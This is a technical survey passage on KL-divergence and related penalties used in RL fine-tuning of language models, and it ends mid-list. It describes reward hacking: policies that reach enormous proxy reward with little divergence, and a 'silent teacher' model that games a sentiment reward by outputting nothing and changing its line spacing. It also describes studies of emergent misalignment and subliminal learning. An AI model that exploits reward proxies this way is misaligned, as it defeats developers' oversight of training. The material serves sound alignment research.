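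To prove this, we can choose a high threshold t and raise the probability that a reply's reward U exceeds it to c/t. These replies all have rewards above t, so they add at least about c to the average reward. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/P(U > t)), where P(U > t) is the original probability. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls to zero as t rises. If P(U > t) = e^(−t), the logarithm equals t and the divergence approaches c nats, so extra reward always requires a divergence that does not vanish.

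As an example, Kwa and colleagues use Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.7. They raise the probability of exceeding t to t^(−0.8), which gives these values:

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | Average reward | KL(π‖π_ref), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 in a million | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.23 |
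| 1,000 | 1.1 in a billion | 0.40% | 6.0 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 in a trillion | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 |

The average reward rises down the table while the divergence falls. If the true value V is light-tailed, its average must approach the base model's as the divergence approaches zero. "Catastrophic" here means that the policy is no better than the base model despite its enormous reward. But if harm is heavy-tailed, the same construction applied to −V gives policies that are arbitrarily bad on average with almost no divergence.

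The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In the last row, a developer would have to sample about a trillion replies from the base model to see one that exceeds the threshold. Kwa and colleagues also point out that a bounded reward prevents the problem, though clipping the reward to bound it can distort the goal. For instance, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would treat all losses beyond the clipping limit as equally bad.

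Light-tailed errors are safer, but only if they are independent of V. If the error X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This can fail without independence. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Selecting replies with ever higher U then selects mediocre replies with large errors, and the average of V tends to 0.

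Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion weights and Starling, which has 7 billion. On 30,000 random token sequences, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal and Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, a more realistic base policy, Starling's scores looked light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof. Since overoptimization occurs in practice, they think errors in real reward models probably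 depend on true quality.

### A reference model that imitates people

Cohen and colleagues find a different weakness, this one in the reference model. A base model predicts what people would write, and developers trust the people more than the prediction. A policy with a small KL divergence from the base model may not be close to how people actually write, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

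Suppose people never take a particular harmful action, but the base model gives it a probability of one in a million. KL(people‖base) is then 0.000001 nats, so the base model is an excellent predictor of what people do. If a policy takes the action 1% of the time, KL(policy‖base) is 0.082 nats, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

The argument that a capable reward maximiser would exploit this gap has four premises:

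- In a new situation, a careful Bayesian imitator must give some probability to many actions that people would never take, because its data do not rule them out.
- The imitator should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviours, since it favours simple explanations.
- Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe, for example as "do whatever maximises this number".
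- A reward maximiser can adopt any behaviour to which the imitator gives some weight, and the KL cost is only the logarithm of that weight.

Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and weights each by 2^(−length), where length is the size of its program in bits. Any hypothesis about how people act has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E occurs and then predicts reward-maximising actions. If the variant needs Δ more bits, its prior weight is 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Until E happens, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the data don't change this ratio. Once E happens, a policy can start maximising reward while adding at most Δ·log 2 nats to the KL divergence.

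The extra bits have to describe the reward, the event, the target level of reward and a search procedure. A search program would probably take hundreds of bits, so the guaranteed bound is not small by RLHF standards. But it covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime. If Δ is 500 bits, the bound is 347 nats, which averages 0.00035 nats per token over a million tokens.

More training data hardly helps, because it eliminates an event E only if E appears in the data, and simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

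### The silent teacher

To test parts of the argument, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was near the state of the art at its release. The trained model played a teacher in a conversation with the original Mixtral as the student. After each of the student's replies, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for its total KL divergence from the original Mixtral.

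With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to output nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the episode. A limit of 10 nats was too small to allow the change of spacing, and the student's replies were not always empty, but most of the teacher's divergence came from moving towards empty output.

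GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named teacher won.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was further from the human data than from the base model, as the argument implies.

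The experiment doesn't test the premise that near-optimal policies are simple. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity doesn't come from the high reward it earns. The evidence is also limited to seven runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had not learned to earn much reward. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and Solomonoff induction is an idealisation that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues reply that if extremely careful reasoning fails in this way, developers should be wary of the same failure as models become more careful.

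### Total and per-token budgets

Most of the silent teacher's divergence came from its first few replies. After a few silences, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence.

The per-token average hides this kind of switch. Ten nats over 256 tokens is 0.04 nats per token, and over 10,000 tokens it is 0.001. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes while keeping the total budget fixed, the per-token average fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. They advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence.

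A fixed per-token limit becomes looser as outputs grow longer. At 0.04 nats per token, a 30,000-token run allows 1,200 nats in total, more than enough to switch to almost any behaviour. A limit on the total would avoid this, but harmless changes of wording also count towards it, so a limit of 10 nats would leave little room for a new style in a long reply.

### Total variation and pessimistic references

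A limit on total variation would do worse than a limit on KL divergence, according to Cohen and colleagues. They prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even when the reference is a perfectly trusted policy. A limit of 0.01 lets a policy take the reward-maximising action 1% of the time even if the reference never takes it. A finite KL divergence rules out any action the reference never takes, but this excludes little when the reference is an ordinary language model, which gives almost every text some probability.

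Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a reference model that can assign zero probability to actions. It keeps a set of hypotheses still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The pessimistic reference gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0. If one of the hypotheses in the set correctly describes the trusted people, the reference never gives an action more probability than they do. Any policy within a KL budget of this reference is then within the same budget of the people.

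The probabilities in the example sum to 0.7, and the agent asks a person for help the rest of the time, with probability 0.3. In theory, requests for help become rare, because the sum of their cubed probabilities over all time is finite.

Nobody could compute this reference exactly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the collection could miss a relevant hypothesis. They also accept that such a reference would hold back an agent whose best actions are ones no person would take.

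### Mode collapse

These experiments date from 2024, and Mixtral and GPT-3.5-turbo are now far behind current models. Since then, much reinforcement learning has moved to tasks whose answers a program can check. The program gives a score of 0 or 1, which is bounded, so the theorem on heavy tails does not apply. Researchers have instead found that KL-regularized training often leads to mode collapse, in which a model keeps only a few of the good answers it used to give.

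GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself often calls for this. Under the optimal policy, the relative probability of two answers a and b is

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)]·exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β]

With β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 makes one answer 22,026 times as likely as another that was equally common before. If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change for any β. A correct method that the base model used for 1% of its correct answers therefore stays at 1%, which suits a developer who wants to preserve the base model but not one who wants variety.

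*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that KL regularization "prevents mode collapse", because the optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The proof is compatible with the example above, where the losing answer keeps a probability of 0.005%. Like Korbak and colleagues, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to reward maximisation, which the KL penalty merely opposes.

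Dymetman gives another explanation of collapse under pass/fail rewards. As β approaches zero, the ideal optimum approaches the base model restricted to correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. Collapse happens when the network cannot represent that distribution. A network can easily memorise one correct answer, but it may be unable to spread its probability over all of them without also producing wrong ones. At low β, even a small gain in correctness outweighs the extra divergence caused by concentrating on one answer.

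Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token without access to the first. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on one of the nine correct sequences. Other policies of the same form stay much closer to the ideal distribution, but they make more mistakes, so they score worse on the objective. Dymetman presents the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction.

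Reversing the KL divergence helps less than commonly believed. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) preserved several styles of solution, while a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) preserved only one. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that either penalty can favour a concentrated policy. For two answers that are equally common under π_ref, with a reward difference of 0.01 and β = 0.001, the optimal policy gives the worse answer 4.8% of the time under KL(π_ref‖π) and 0.005% of the time under KL(π‖π_ref). The first figure is about a thousand times higher, but still far below the reference policy's 50%.

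The paper's remedy raises the rewards of good answers that are rare under the base model until the optimal policy gives all good answers equal probability. In tests on language and chemistry models, this improved variety without lowering quality. It also deliberately moves the policy away from the base model's proportions, so if the reward wrongly counts a rare harmful answer as good, that answer becomes as common as the good ones.

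### Penalties that grow faster for rare actions

The chi-squared divergence and the maximum ratio both rise much faster than KL divergence when a rare action becomes common. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference, and the maximum ratio is the largest value of π/π_ref over all outputs.

| Change in an action's probability | KL(π‖π_ref), in nats | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio |
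|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| One in a million to 0.1% | 0.006 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 10,000 |
| One in a million to 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared is the right measure when a reward model has learned from the base model's replies. The average error under the new policy is the average of (π/π_ref)·|error| under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

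√[(1 + chi-squared) × average squared error under the reference]

Suppose the reward model is exact except for the one-in-a-million action, which it overrates by 100 points. The root-mean-square error on the base model's replies is only 0.1. A policy that takes the action 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, but its average error is 1, almost exactly the bound. The inequality also limits the average error under heavy tails when the error has a finite variance. In the Student's t example, the KL divergence fell from 0.23 to 0.012 nats as the threshold rose, while chi-squared rose from about 570 to 360,000.

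If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a reply up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as before. Adding a chi-squared term lowers this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

In an example adapted from Huang and colleagues, the base model gives a decent answer 50% of the time, a useless one 49.9% of the time, and each of two unusual answers 0.05% of the time. The decent answer is worth 0.5, one unusual answer is worth 1, and the other is worth 0. Neither unusual answer appears in the preference data, so the reward model may swap their scores. If it does, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.05 gives the worthless unusual answer 96% of the time. Under their chi-squared penalty, which includes a factor of one half, the optimal policy at the same β gives the decent answer 99.4% of the time and the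 worthless unusual one 0.6%. Raising β to 0.15 makes the KL-penalized policy give the decent answer 94% of the time, but Huang and colleagues construct harder cases in which no β works well.

Their experiment also suggests that adding a chi-squared term to direct preference optimization (DPO) mainly makes it more tolerant of a badly chosen β. DPO trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used the modified version to train a Pythia model with 1 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline.

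| β | Passes through the data | With chi-squared term | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the noise. The added term makes the penalty stronger at the same β, so part of the advantage in the other rows may come from stronger regularization in general.

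Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a related guarantee for rewards that correlate with the true goal under the base policy. If the correlation is ρ, and both rewards are in units of their standard deviations under the base policy, then

true improvement ≥ (1/ρ)·[measured improvement − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared)]

With ρ = 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a measured improvement of 1 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.63. This divergence compares the policies' occupancy measures, which is Laidlaw and colleagues' term for how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

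In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, penalising changes in occupancy mattered more than choosing chi-squared over KL. They simulated an insulin controller whose reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The base policy's true score was −72.6. Penalising changes in the dose at each step did not improve it (−73.4 with KL and −74.8 with chi-squared), because slightly smaller doses eventually moved blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in occupancy raised it to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. In single-turn RLHF, where action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between action and occupancy penalties to matter for language-model agents that act over many turns.

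Chi-squared divergence is hard to use on long replies. It is at least exp(KL) − 1, so a policy that diverges by 20 nats, perhaps mostly through harmless wording, has a chi-squared divergence of at least 485 million. Estimates from samples would depend almost entirely on a few replies. A chi-squared penalty also does little to stop a policy from losing common behaviour. Dropping an answer that the base model gave 10% of the time gives a divergence of only 0.11, about the same as under KL(π‖π_ref).

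Huang and colleagues acknowledge the worry that such a penalty could be too conservative. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a correct answer earns 1 point, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy solves it 96% of the time under a KL penalty but only 1.1% of the time under their chi-squared penalty. Limiting the policy this much makes sense if the reward model has never scored such answers before, but not if a program has checked them.

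Capping the probability ratio leads to the same conflict. With a cap of 100, the one-in-a-million harmful action can't exceed one in 10,000, whatever the reward, but the one-in-a-thousand correct answer can't exceed one in 10. Raising the cap to 1,000 allows the model to always give the correct answer, but it also allows the harmful action to reach one in a thousand.

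## Which distances track preserved behaviour

In theory, a model can change a lot while its KL divergence from the base model stays small, but that doesn't establish what usually happens in training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned many models and tested which distance from the base model best predicted how much old ability each one lost. The best predictor was KL(π_ref‖π) on inputs from the new task, and distances between weights or hidden states were much worse. Other experiments found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, and some penalties that prevent forgetting don't use KL divergence.

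### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They repeated the training with different settings to produce dozens of models, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the drop in score on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge and coding for the language model and opening drawers for the robot. Reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them as it improved the new task, most sharply when that task was mathematics.

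Comparing distances required many fully trained models, so the experiment used a small image classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. The classifier was then fine-tuned to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even digit accepted as the answer for an even digit, and forgetting was measured on the clothing. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic function of each distance explains.

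| Distance from the base model | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Hidden-state change, Euclidean | 0.55 |
| Hidden-state change, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

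Invariance alone does not explain this ranking. Total variation is as invariant as KL divergence, and renaming the ten discrete labels does not change even the Euclidean distance between probabilities. The Fisher-weighted distance's rank is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, where the distance should approximate KL divergence for small changes. Perhaps the weights moved too far for the approximation to hold.

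Reinforcement learning left many weights exactly the same, but only because the training code stored them in a 16-bit format that rounds small changes away. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically and no weights stayed exactly the same. The count of changed weights therefore depended on the number format, not on behaviour, and doesn't explain why reinforcement learning forgets less.

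Two further tests suggest that the distribution a model learns matters more than the training algorithm. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues found the perfectly accurate set of labels closest to the base model in KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When they instead fine-tuned on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, the result matched that model's trade-off.

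Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the base model because it trains on the model's own outputs. Suppose any even digit is a correct response to an image of a 4, and the base model answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives a policy that answers "4" 75% of the time and "2" 25% of the time. Its KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.22 nats, the lowest possible for a policy that is always right. Supervised training on labels that are always "2" leads to a policy that is also always right, but its KL(π‖π_ref) is 1.61 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest KL(π‖π_ref). However, the better predictor of preserved behaviour was KL(π_ref‖π), which is infinite for any policy that never makes a mistake the base model sometimes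 makes.

### Why the new task might predict changes elsewhere

Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why a change in the model's behaviour on new-task inputs accompanies damage to its behaviour on other inputs. Part of the reason is that the model uses the same weights for both kinds of input, and training moves those weights only in directions that affect the new task.

Suppose a model predicts a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The new task uses the input (1, 0), and an old task uses (0.6, 0.8). Gradient descent on the new task changes only w₁. If w₁ changes by δ, the KL divergence is 0.5δ² on the new input and 0.18δ² on the old one. The old task's divergence is always 36% of the new task's, so either can be calculated from the other.

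The 36% depends on how much the old and new inputs overlap. It would be zero for an old input of (0, 1), and if a new task has several inputs, some could affect old behaviour more than others. Divergence on the new input also stops tracking divergence on the old one if something besides the task's gradient moves the weights. If weight decay lowers w₂ by 1, the divergence is 0.32 nats on the old input (0.6, 0.8) and zero on the new one.

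The relationship should therefore be close within one task and looser across tasks, and experiments roughly support this. R² was 0.96 for the digit classifier and 0.71 for Shenfeld and colleagues' language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) pooled several models, methods and datasets and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(π_ref‖π) and forgetting, or an R² of about 0.27. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset, but on another, the models that had moved further had often lost less of their ability to follow instructions. Each of those correlations used only six models, so the reversal could be chance.

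Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue for measuring divergence on the old task itself. Let D be the average per-token KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, KL(π_old‖π), over the old policy's replies to old-task prompts. If replies have at most H tokens and rewards span a range B, the average old-task reward changes by at most

B·√(H·D/2)

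If replies are 200 tokens long and the divergence D on old-task prompts is 0.0001 nats per token, average reward on the old task can fall by at most a tenth of the reward range. At D = 0.01, the bound equals the whole range and so guarantees nothing. Divergence measured on new-task prompts gives no such bound unless those prompts are similar to the old-task prompts.

### A weight penalty that worked

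Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows results for a model with 4 billion weights. GSPO is related to GRPO but omits the KL term.

| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
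| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO, KL penalty on new-task prompts | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Penalty on selected weights | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused a lot of forgetting here, unlike in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. The KL penalty helped this model somewhat, but across three model sizes it consistently reduced learning and did not reliably improve final accuracy.

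The method in the last row records which weights in each matrix moved most during a task. During later tasks, it penalises the sum of the absolute changes in those weights. On a wider set of tests, the model trained this way averaged 64.3%, compared with 50.9% after GSPO and 59.5% before this training. Its KL divergence on old-task prompts also stayed much lower than GSPO's.

This penalty depends on how the network is parameterized. Rescaling the weights without changing the function could change both which weights move most and how much a given change in behaviour adds to the penalty. But training on each task started from the weights left by the previous one, and nobody reparameterized the network between tasks, so this dependence was unlikely to cause problems.

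It is less clear why the method works. Luo and colleagues argue that the weights that move most tend to have large Fisher values, if other influences on movement are similar across weights. Choosing the protected weights at random did remove nearly all the benefit, giving a final accuracy of 56.2%. However, the Fisher approximation uses squared changes, and penalising squared changes in the same weights gave an accuracy of only 57.4%. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the squared penalty tolerating small changes in many weights, which add up.

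This success is consistent with the low R² for weight distances. A model whose important weights hardly move will keep its old behaviour, but so may a model whose weights move a long way. Constraining a distance can therefore limit forgetting even if that distance predicts forgetting poorly when training is unconstrained.

### Preserving alignment

Safety behaviour is harder to preserve than accuracy on a known task, because nobody can list all the prompts on which it matters. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods that use a small set of well-behaved examples, called alignment data. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 alignment examples to try to keep it well behaved elsewhere. In the other, they trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using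 conversations in which users proposed only correct answers. The model became better at arithmetic but also began to agree with wrong answers. The alignment data here showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities.

Every method traded learning against alignment:

- A KL penalty towards the original model, computed on the alignment data, gave one of the two best trade-offs in the medical experiment and did well in the other.
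- Direct preference optimization on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers was the other leading method in the medical experiment.
- Penalising changes in hidden states on the alignment data looked promising in the arithmetic experiment.
- Gradient projection removes the part of each training step that lies along the gradient of the alignment data. It had the best result in the arithmetic experiment.
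- Safe LoRA, which projects an adapter's weight changes onto a direction associated with safety training, did poorly in both.
- Mixing the alignment data into the training set slightly lowered general alignment in the medical experiment. Giving those examples more weight raised it, but the model learned less of the task.

The seventh method, which keeps the adapters for the task and the alignment data in separate subspaces, did too badly to plot. Results on arithmetic varied widely across six training seeds, so the order of the leading methods on that task is uncertain.

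The choice of alignment data also limited what any method could protect. The model stopped agreeing with wrong greatest-common-divisor answers only when the alignment data included corrections of such answers, and corrections about capital cities did not carry over. This is the problem of overlapping inputs again, and changing the distance does not solve it.

Kaczér and colleagues computed their penalties on the fine-tuning data instead. They compared several defences on four sets of subtly harmful examples, covering code, law, medicine and security. The table shows their results for the model with 7 billion weights, averaged over the four sets. "Within the topic" refers to held-out questions like those in training. A high figure there means the model learned the behaviour in the examples.

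| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned within the topic | Incoherent on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Hidden-state distance | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% ordinary examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
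| 5% ordinary examples, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The persona-vector method adds a direction associated with evil behaviour to the hidden states during training, so training puts less pressure on the weights to produce that shift. An inoculation prompt tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant. For the last row, Kaczér and colleagues selected harmless examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and left out refusals.

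The penalty on squared hidden-state distance did not affect general misalignment. It also let the model learn the altered arithmetic that the KL penalty had blocked, so it seems to have constrained very little at the chosen strength. Azarbal and colleagues' more promising version measured hidden states on alignment data, at every layer instead of every fifth, so the two results together are weak evidence against hidden-state penalties in general.

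The KL penalty roughly halved how much the model learned within the topic, whereas the selected examples hardly affected it. In a small test of reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence and to 88% with a KL penalty. With a persona vector, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength.

Kaczér and colleagues also describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model can become generally misaligned with a smaller weight change than it needs to become misaligned on one topic only. A penalty on the size of the weight change could therefore favour general misalignment, the outcome developers most want to avoid. Soligo and colleagues also found that KL regularization was effective but fragile, because the misalignment spread after a little further training without the KL penalty.

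### Penalising drift in one trait

A developer who knows which trait to prevent can penalise that trait alone. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests this on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. The researchers used a system prompt to make a teacher model malicious, had it write number sequences, and filtered the results. A student model trained on the filtered sequences gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 29.55% of the time.

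Liu and colleagues' penalty uses a fixed set of questions, each with some answers that express the trait and some that don't. The training code computes the student's log-probability per token for every answer and combines them into a single weighted score. The weights come from comparing the base model's answers under system prompts that do and do not call for the trait. Small changes in the score are not penalised, but outside a narrow band, which they call a corridor, the penalty grows with the square of the excess.

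| Penalty on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the number task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.55% | 99.87% |
| Corridor | 6.45% | 99.88% |
| KL, coefficient 0.5 | 26.29% | 99.16% |
| KL, coefficient 1 | 20.06% | 96.36% |
| KL, coefficient 2 | 9.87% | 91.11% |
| KL, coefficient 5 | 3.57% | 87.55% |

The KL penalty produced a lower rate of misaligned answers than the corridor only when it reduced accuracy by about 12 points. The misalignment rates vary by several points between the three training seeds, but the difference in accuracy is clear. A KL penalty penalizes every change in the outputs it covers, including changes the task requires.

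In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, however, the corridor lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points in five experiments on preferences for animals. Ordinary training had passed on a noticeable preference in only one of the five, the owl experiment, where the corridor cut the preference from 17.8% to 0.6%.

Liu and colleagues compute the score from output probabilities, so rescaling the weights or hidden states without changing those probabilities leaves the score unchanged. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on internal coordinates, even though they describe the score as a position along a trait direction. The score does depend on the choice of questions and answers and, because of the division by length, on the tokenizer. Luo and colleagues' penalty on selected weights is a better example of a coordinate-dependent penalty that preserved behaviour.

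The corridor takes little compute because it is narrow, but this means developers have to name the trait in advance, and a model can change in any other way without penalty. Even for the named trait, the score tracks behaviour only loosely. Two students trained on different portions of the malicious data ended with the same score, 2.17, but one gave misaligned answers 33% of the time and the other 13%.

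### Changes at a few tokens

Reinforcement learning often changes a model's predictions at only a few tokens. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared a base model with 32 billion weights to two versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. At each position in the trained models' replies, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions. This measure is a symmetric relative of KL divergence and never exceeds 0.69 nats. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the model trained with GRPO, and at more than 83% for the model trained with DAPO, a variant without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

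The few changed positions accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The team let the base model write solutions to competition problems but took the next token from the GRPO model wherever the two disagreed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per reply, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching the GRPO model. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the GRPO model's replies lowered accuracy back to 8%. The DAPO model had improved more, and reproducing its 44% accuracy took about 280 replaced tokens per reply.

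The average KL divergence per token cannot distinguish large changes at a few positions from a slight change everywhere. As with the silent teacher, it makes a few decisive changes look small. In a reply of 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.5 nats at 20 positions and zero elsewhere averages 0.01 nats, the same as a divergence of 0.01 nats at every position.

The substituted tokens mostly looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the originals, yet they changed the course of the reasoning. Developers therefore can't assume that replacing a word with a synonym is harmless. These results come from mathematics, and nobody has yet shown that changes in safety behaviour are as concentrated.

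### KL penalties in current recipes

Researchers working on reasoning models now commonly leave out the KL penalty, as DAPO does. Luo and colleagues say that DAPO and GSPO both dropped it so that models could learn more. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) treat GRPO without a penalty as the standard method and add one only for comparison. This fits the trend that Lambert reports in recipes for models that use tools. The models trained in the research papers are small and medium-sized, so the papers are weak evidence of what the largest developers do.

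In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning stayed close to the base model without a penalty. That may not justify leaving the penalty out, because Shen and colleagues found substantial forgetting even when training on a fixed set of problems. For each test problem, they compared the model's success rate with the best it had reached at any earlier checkpoint. Measured at each problem's best checkpoint, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, trained on mathematics, had gained an average of 28.2 points, but it had lost 17.5 of them by the end. Its average accuracy still rose by 10.7 points, so the usual training curve would have shown only the improvement.

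Adding a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) reduced both learning and forgetting, and did not reliably stop training from collapsing at high learning rates. It worked better on coding, where the base model could already solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts. A penalty towards the base model can only protect abilities the base model already had, and much of what the model forgot in mathematics had been learned during training.

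Shen and colleagues had more success with replay, which stores correct solutions from earlier in the run and keeps training on them. For the 8-billion-weight model, replay reduced the loss from 17.5 points to 4.5 and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. Apart from a constant, the replay term equals the KL divergence of the current policy from the stored solutions, KL(stored‖π). Replay is therefore also a KL penalty, but its reference is the model's own growing collection of correct solutions instead of the base model.

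## Choosing and testing a penalty

"Stay close to the base model" is too vague an instruction to implement or to test. Suppose a team is training a model that reviews people's drafts. The team wants better advice on structure, but the model must keep telling writers when a draft is bad. Before picking a formula, the team should write down four things:

- Behaviour. The model calls a bad draft bad.
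- Inputs. This applies to every kind of draft that users send, including rare kinds such as eulogies, and not only to the essays in the training set.
- Sampler. Users will get replies at temperature 0.7.
- Outcome space. The verdict must stay the same, but the wording may change.

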